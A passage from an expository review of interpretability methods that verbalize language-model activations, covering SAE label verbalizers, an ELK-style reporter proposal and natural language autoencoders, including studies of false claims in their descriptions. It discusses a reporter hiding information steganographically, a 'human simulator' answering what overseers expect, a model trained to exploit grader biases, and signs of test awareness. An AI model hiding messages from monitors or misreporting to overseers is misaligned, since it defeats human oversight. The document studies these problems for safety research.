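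The untrained model is a weak baseline for guessing without the direction, because it hasn't learned which kinds of label are common. A stricter control would be a verbalizer trained on the same labels with the directions shuffled among the features. The experiments with different strengths roughly indicate how it would do. A verbalizer trained at $\alpha=0.01$, a twentieth of the usual strength, agreed with 19, 16 and 44.5 per cent of the references in the same three sets. A verbalizer with no direction should do no better. On this estimate, at least 33 percentage points of the agreement in each set depend on reading the direction clearly.

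The same verbalizer agreed with 56 to 66 per cent of the references on another dictionary for the same layer, so it can't simply have memorized the labels of one dictionary.

Changing the direction changes the label in sensible ways. When the researchers added a direction for rivers to one for overflowing, the verbalizer wrote "river overflow". When they reversed the direction for "lessons learned", it wrote "lesson plan". The second result also shows that the verbalizer readily writes a fluent label that describes nothing the autoencoder found. Feature activations in a standard sparse autoencoder are never negative, so no feature activates in the reversed direction.

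The verbalizer may also repeat mistakes from its training. *SAEVerbalizer* measures agreement with labels that other models inferred from activating passages, and acknowledges that agreement doesn't establish correctness. Filtering removed labels that fitted those passages badly, but it kept labels that fitted them well even when the passages were unrepresentative. In one selected case the verbalizer improved on its reference, writing "forever" where Neuronpedia had "lasting, enduring, eternal states". In another it wrote "lively atmosphere" for a feature whose strongest token was always "lively", even in passages about debates and music.

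So the labels from both direction-only methods are unlikely to be pure guesses, but neither method shows that its labels describe what the features do. The additional training by He and colleagues addresses this more directly because it rewards labels whose texts activate the feature.

A direction alone also doesn't determine which inputs activate a feature, because that depends on the earlier layers and the encoder too.

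## Descriptions trained to reconstruct the activation

An explainer trained on reference labels can learn the mistakes in them. Training doesn't need reference labels if the explainer's text can be graded another way, for example by measuring how well a second network can rebuild the activation from it. An explainer that wrote only what an observer would expect should then score lower, because its text would leave out what the observer missed. But a text can help the second network rebuild the activation even if it describes the activation incorrectly.

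### A reporter that another network depends on

The Alignment Research Center gave a prize to a proposal of this kind, which splits the AI that predicts the vault footage into two networks. A reporter processes the first half of a video, and a predictor has to predict the second half. The predictor can learn about the first half only by asking the reporter questions in ordinary language. The reporter also trains on questions that people have answered, which is meant to keep its language ordinary.

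Suppose that thieves have replaced the diamond with a glass copy in half of the videos, and that each video ends with a jeweller testing the stone. No person could detect the swap from the first half of a video, but the AI can. A human simulator answers that the diamond is safe every time. The predictor can only guess the test result from those answers, but it can be right every time if it gets a direct translator's answers instead. Training would therefore favour the direct translator, as long as some of the videos require a better understanding than a person has.

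The researchers who proposed this also described how it could fail. The predictor might ask what the video looked like and do the analysis itself. A human simulator can answer that, so it would no longer be at a disadvantage. Limiting the length of the answers makes this harder but could also make the system worse at prediction.

The reporter might also use steganography, hiding a message in ordinary-looking text. It could write "the diamond is safe" when the diamond is there and "the diamond's safe" when it is gone. The reporter would then be wrong about every theft, but its answers could give the predictor as much information as true ones. A penalty on needless variation would discourage this particular code. One of the proposal's coauthors accepted that such simple remedies don't solve the general problem.

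It also matters what the second network has to reconstruct. In the proposal, the answers must help to predict the video. If they only had to help rebuild the AI's internal state, even the random-seed reporter would do well. With $A$ for the answer and $S$ for which of the four internal states in the earlier table is the real one,

$$I(A;S)=1 \text{ (direct translator)},\qquad 0 \text{ (human simulator)},\qquad 1 \text{ (random-seed reporter)}$$

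The random-seed reporter's answers give no information about the diamond, but they narrow down the internal state as much as true answers do.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a system from Anthropic called a natural language autoencoder (NLA). Its verbalizer describes an activation, part of a language model's internal state, in text, and its reconstructor turns that description back into an activation.

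The verbalizer starts as a copy of the target network. Its prompt asks for a description of the activation, which replaces the vector of a placeholder token in the prompt. The verbalizer then writes the description as four or five short passages. The reconstructor is another copy of the target, cut off after the layer the activation came from. It reads the description and outputs a vector.

Let $h$ be the real activation, scaled to length 1, and $\hat h(z)$ the vector that the reconstructor produces from the description $z$. The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

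$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h(z)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average activation. An FVE of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than guessing the average every time, and an FVE of 1 means it is perfect. At 0.7, the squared error is 30 per cent of what guessing the average would give.

The reconstructor learns to approximate the real activation by ordinary regression. The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because it picks words one at a time, and the reconstruction error cannot be backpropagated through those choices. In the versions for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes the ones with the smallest reconstruction error more likely.

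Training was unstable when it started from plain copies of the target model, and the verbalizer wrote nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore added a warm start. They cut passages off at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 write a summary listing the features a language model would use to predict what came next. They then trained the verbalizer to write these summaries from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summaries. The warm start typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

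Claude read the passages but had no access to the activations, so each summary was a guess about what the network was doing. The verbalizer therefore starts by imitating an observer. A penalty during reinforcement learning also keeps its writing close to the style it learned in the warm start. Without these measures, nothing in the training would require readable text. In some early runs with no warm start, the descriptions became gibberish while the FVE rose.

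The two objections to the prize-winning proposal also apply here. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for steganography by paraphrasing the descriptions, translating them into French and shuffling their bullet points. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text. The verbalizer could also score well by copying the target's input, and it does sometimes quote whole sentences. It cannot copy every input in full, because a description has fewer than 500 tokens and many inputs are longer.

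### Picking out a state without describing it

Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction tests only whether a description picks out the right activation. In their example about softening bad news, the words "sorry" and "unfortunately" might be enough to reconstruct the activation. Deleting the claim about the model's decision would then not lower the reconstruction score. Replacing it with a claim that the model was estimating the reader's social class would change the score only to the extent that the new words changed the reconstructed vector.

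The mathematics supports them. If the reconstructor is as good as it can be, its output points in the direction of the average activation among those for which the verbalizer writes $z$:

$$\mu(z)=\mathbb{E}[h\mid z]$$

This average depends on when the verbalizer writes $z$, not on what $z$ means in English. If the verbalizer wrote "cats" for every text about dogs and "dogs" for every text about cats, a reconstructor trained alongside it could learn the swap and reconstruct the activations just as accurately. The warm start makes a complete swap unlikely, since both networks begin with the usual meanings.

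Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, point out that this kind of training also ignores some true information. When all vectors have length 1, the smallest possible average error for a description is

$$2-2\,\lVert \mu(z)\rVert$$

so a description earns a reward only if it makes the average longer. In their example, an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. The last row of the table is an added comparison.

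| Description | Activations it allows | Average | Smallest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1) | (0, 0) | 2 |
| "left or right" | (1, 0), (−1, 0) | (0, 0) | 2 |
| "right or up" | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.59 |

Both descriptions rule out half of the possibilities, so each gives one bit of information. But "left or right" does not improve the reconstruction, because the two directions cancel out. Exact cancellation is unlikely in real activations with thousands of dimensions, though partial cancellation may be common.

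### True themes and invented details

The descriptions contain many false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text and used a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to split the descriptions into claims and check each against the text. About 64 per cent of the claims about themes were true, compared with 28 per cent of those that named a person, place or other entity and 24 per cent of those that gave a specific detail.

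Most of the false claims were related to the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description falsely stated that the text mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, the official annals of the Joseon dynasty. Someone who knew only the subject might well have guessed the same title.

When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the autoencoder on each of the last ten tokens of a text, claims that appeared at several tokens were also more often true than claims that appeared once. One would expect this if the theme stays in the activations from token to token while the verbalizer's output includes new made-up details each time. They recommend reading the descriptions for repeated themes and treating individual claims with suspicion.

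They also deleted claims one at a time and measured the change in reconstruction error. Deleting a true claim raised the error more on average than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the text raised it more than deleting an unrelated one. Both differences were noisy. Šekrst and Geld think the reconstructor is responding to closeness rather than truth, since a test of truth would treat all false claims alike. But a claim that names the right dynasty and the wrong king is partly true, so the result doesn't show that truth has no influence.

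If true claims help more than false ones, further training should reduce the rate of false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate stayed roughly flat. Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models and found that the rate rose.

Lek and colleagues also tested four autoencoders that Anthropic had released. One judge read the original text and marked each claim in the description as supported, contradicted or unsupported. Another judge saw only the description. It answered questions about the text, such as its topic, language and tense, and picked the text's real continuation from ten candidates.

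| Target network | Claims contradicted or unsupported | Questions about the text answered correctly | Continuations picked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92.6% | 79.4% | 98.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.1% | 84.7% | 96.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.3% | 85.7% | 98.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.4% | 82.7% | 99.0% |

A description can evidently contain many false claims and still be very useful for identifying the text. One source passage gave Di'Jonn Grizzell as the real name behind the stage name Jonn Hart. The description correctly conveyed that the passage gave someone's real name, but it gave that name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell.

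In the repeated training runs, descriptions became both more informative and less reliable. Lek and colleagues paired similar texts that gave opposite answers to a question. For example, "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" give opposite answers to "Who lent the book?" Without a description, a judge gave each answer a probability of about 0.5. With a description from the warm start, the typical probability of the right answer was between 0.60 and 0.67, depending on the model. With a description from late in training, it was between 0.68 and 0.82.

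Meanwhile, the share of unsupported and contradicted claims grew, as did the number of writing defects. Lek and colleagues combined the two into an index, which correlated with FVE at 0.78 to 0.96 across the checkpoints of each run. Any two quantities that rise during training will correlate, so this doesn't show that a better reconstruction requires more false claims. A language model gave all the verdicts. Both this judge and the target networks differed from Anthropic's, which may explain why Anthropic found no increase.

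### Adding noise to the activation

Lek and colleagues then tried to reward the information that ordinary reconstruction ignores. In their version, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor gets the description and a noisy copy of the activation, and has to remove the noise. The verbalizer gets a larger reward the more its description helps the reconstructor do this across many noise levels.

Suppose the activation in the four-direction example points right, at (1, 0), and the noisy copy is (0.55, 0.5) after rescaling. This point is almost as close to "up" as to "right". At the noise level in the example, the probability of "right" is about 0.51 without a description. The description "left or right" excludes "up", and since "left" is far away, the probability of "right" rises to about 0.96. The new reward for "left or right" is roughly one bit, which is the amount of information the description contains.

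Flow-NLA reduced the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 78–84 per cent with ordinary reconstruction to 61–73 per cent across Qwen, Gemma and Apertus, an open model from Switzerland. Its descriptions were about as useful for answering questions and had fewer writing defects. Rewarding more kinds of information seems to help, but most claims were still unsupported or contradicted. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the new reward still favours predicting the activation over being right about the text.

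One could instead train the verbalizer directly on whether its claims fit the text. Lek and colleagues warn that this would bias descriptions away from what the activation contains. The verbalizer might then add true details that it inferred from the rest of the passage, even if the activation didn't contain them.

### Starting from false summaries

Another group of researchers tested how much the result depends on Claude's summaries. They trained one autoencoder for Qwen2.5 7B in the usual way. For a second, they told Claude to identify what mattered in each passage and then write something related but entirely false. For an advertisement about Latin American textile art, for instance, Claude wrote that the craft came from fourteenth-century Portuguese fishing villages. A separate Claude model later judged which of the verbalizers' claims were true of the text.

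| | Ordinary summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE at the end of training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end of training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

By the end of training, the two autoencoders reconstructed activations almost equally well, although 99.3 per cent of one verbalizer's claims were implausible. Reinforcement learning made that verbalizer's claims slightly more plausible. It made the ordinary verbalizer's claims less plausible, consistent with the increase in false claims that Lek and colleagues found.

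The experiment shows that a high FVE does not require descriptions to be mostly true, but it doesn't show that the false claims produced the high score. Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the passage correctly, even when it was supposed to write only falsehoods. The last paragraph of a description is about that word, and an autoencoder trained only on last paragraphs reached an FVE of 0.67. A few true words at the end may therefore account for most of the score.

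The same researchers also added irrelevant material to ordinary summaries. In one version, every summary ended with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The verbalizer learned to write this sentence in the warm start but stopped doing so within the first 100 of 780 steps of reinforcement learning. In another version, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the wording of each summary. After 100 steps, 9 per cent of the descriptions still mentioned Carthage, and after 200, 0.6 per cent did.

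These descriptions were limited to 150 tokens, so a sentence that was the same for every activation took up space without helping the reconstructor. Training for reconstruction can therefore remove content that doesn't vary with the activation, which is the most extreme kind of expectation-fitting. It is much less effective at removing false content that varies with the activation.

### One false word in a true description

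Denamganaï tested directly whether a description separates true claims from false ones, using a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5 7B with its own reconstructor as the reader. The reconstructor turned two candidate descriptions into vectors, and the test selected the candidate whose vector was closer to the real activation. This setup favored the autoencoder, because a human reader would have no access to the real activation and would not have trained with the verbalizer.

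The verbalizer's description of an activation won all 320 comparisons against descriptions of activations from other conversations. Denamganaï then had another model change a single claim in the original description, in one case replacing "trademark" with "copyright". The original won only 60.2 per cent of comparisons against these altered versions, averaged over 35 conversations (95 per cent confidence interval 47 to 73), where guessing would give 50 per cent.

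The geometry explains why one false word makes so little difference. The reconstructed vector is already about 22 degrees away from the real activation. Changing one word moves it by another 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to the existing error. If the angle between the two were exactly 90 degrees, the new error $\theta'$ would satisfy

$$\cos\theta'=\cos 22^\circ\times\cos 1.6^\circ\approx 0.9268 \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad \theta'\approx 22.06^\circ$$

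The measured increase for a rival with one false claim was also 0.06 degrees. A light paraphrase that kept every claim true added 1.78 degrees, about 30 times as much. A description of another activation added 23.86 degrees. The score therefore depended more on wording than on whether the altered claim was true.

A private code between the verbalizer and the reconstructor probably isn't the cause. Rewriting a description in different words typically moved the reconstruction by 2.1 per cent of the distance to another activation's description. Shuffling the words moved it by 15.2 per cent, so word order matters more than word choice, but the rivals kept the original order.

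The main weakness is that Denamganaï assumes the verbalizer's original descriptions are true. Lek and colleagues found that over 90 per cent of the claims from a released Qwen autoencoder were unsupported or contradicted. If the same was true here, many of the comparisons were between two false claims, and a result near 50 per cent would be unsurprising. A stricter version would check each original claim against the conversation before altering it. The study is also a draft based on a single autoencoder, and the rival descriptions were edited texts rather than a verbalizer's own mistakes.

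The results may show a weak preference for truth. When Denamganaï swapped single words without making sure that the swap changed a claim, the original won between 48 and 51 per cent of the time. But the difference between these results and 60.2 per cent is uncertain because there were so few conversations.

### Are the details guesses?

A natural reading of these experiments is that the verbalizer gets the gist from the activation and fills in the details from its prior. This would explain why themes are more reliable than details and why false details tend to fit the subject. The warm start also encourages the verbalizer to fill in details. Claude was told to be specific and to include examples from the text, so the verbalizer learned a style that calls for details even when the activation doesn't determine them.

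Reconstruction does little to discourage such guesses. Suppose an activation encodes that a text is about a Joseon king, but not which one. The description "a Joseon king" would be accurate, but adding a specific name would probably make it wrong. If the name were a pure guess, the reconstructor would learn to ignore it. The verbalizer would use a few extra tokens on the name but would not be penalized for getting it wrong.

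On this reading, the theme of a description is lossy but faithful, while its details are what someone who knew the theme would guess. Some feature labels also combine faithful content with details fitted to expectations.

The Carthage experiments suggest this is only part of the explanation. If invented details were useless, training should have removed at least some of them to save space, as it removed Carthage. Instead, the share of false claims rose in several runs, so some false details may help the reconstructor. For example, "Ellzell" is the wrong name for the passage about Jonn Hart, but it shares its last four letters with the correct one, "Grizzell", and might bring the reconstruction closer than no name would. Such a detail is inaccurate but still depends on the activation, and someone who knew only the theme would not expect it.

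False details may also persist because including details improves reconstruction on average. Some of the details are right, and the verbalizer may be unable to distinguish them from the wrong ones. A useful experiment would be to change one detail in a text, such as the king's name, and have the verbalizer describe both versions many times.

| Source of the false name | Result of changing the king in the text |
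|---|---|
| The verbalizer's prior | The description keeps naming the same few well-known kings |
| A garbled report of the real name | The false names change too, and resemble the real ones |
| A code shared with the reconstructor | Each real king tends to get his own false name, with no resemblance |

Only the first result would show that the details are fitted to expectations. The other two would show that the verbalizer was using the activation. But in all three cases, the names would mislead a reader who took them literally.

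### Claims about the network

All these figures for true and false claims come from comparing descriptions with the text the network was reading. Anyone can make that comparison, but a description that is accurate about the text may still be inaccurate about the activation. Lek and colleagues left out claims about future text and hidden computation because their judge could not check them.

A claim that the text doesn't support may be right about the network. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the line break, the descriptions mentioned a rabbit, a word that had not yet appeared. The researchers edited a description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two vectors to the network's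 activation. The couplet then ended with "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit" in roughly half the attempts.

The same description also referred to lines of verse that didn't exist, so a correct claim about the network can appear next to invented claims about the text. Šekrst and Geld accept that experiments like this show the edited words pick out a state that influences the output. They don't think it follows that the state plays the role the description gives it, such as a plan or a belief.

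The strongest evidence that the descriptions don't merely fit human expectations is a case in which they were surprising. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. Before one such answer in Russian, the descriptions repeatedly referred to Russian, starting before the message mentioned vodka. The network still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". In five conversations, each answered in a different language, the descriptions mentioned the language of the answer well in advance and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

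Few people who read those messages would have expected this. The descriptions led the researchers to suspect that some training examples combined a translated question with an untranslated answer, and they later found such examples. Nobody had asked the verbalizer about Russian, so it couldn't have taken the idea from a question, as a system that answers questions about activations could have. Still, the researchers picked these cases because they were interesting, so the cases don't show how often a surprising claim is correct.

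The verbalizer's own knowledge is harder to rule out as a source in another of Anthropic's tests. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented Oxford study listing biases in the systems that grade language models, then taught it to exploit those biases. The autoencoder's training texts didn't mention the study, but some descriptions named it. Since the verbalizer began as a copy of the same model, it could have been repeating information from its earlier training, as LIT's verbalizer did with the invented people.

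A comparison between layers suggests that the activations also mattered. Descriptions from autoencoders for a later layer often mentioned individual biases but not the grading systems behind them, and earlier work had also found no features for that idea in later layers. If the verbalizers for both layers started from the same model, information already in that model can't by itself explain the difference.

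Some claims have no independent check. Descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations often included the claim that the model was being tested, even when this appeared nowhere in its written answer. The claim became less frequent after researchers made the test prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld object that a state representing artificial wording or a familiar test format would change in the same way. The experiment is therefore evidence that something in the network distinguishes tests from ordinary use, but not that the network believes it is being tested.

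These results also don't carry over directly to feature labels, because an activation description covers everything at one token, while a label has to cover one feature across many texts. One researcher collected activation descriptions for the passages that most strongly activated each of 40 features in Gemma 3 27B, then had Claude write labels from the descriptions alone. These labels scored about as well as labels written from the passages themselves, but both were close to chance, so we can learn little about either method from the comparison.
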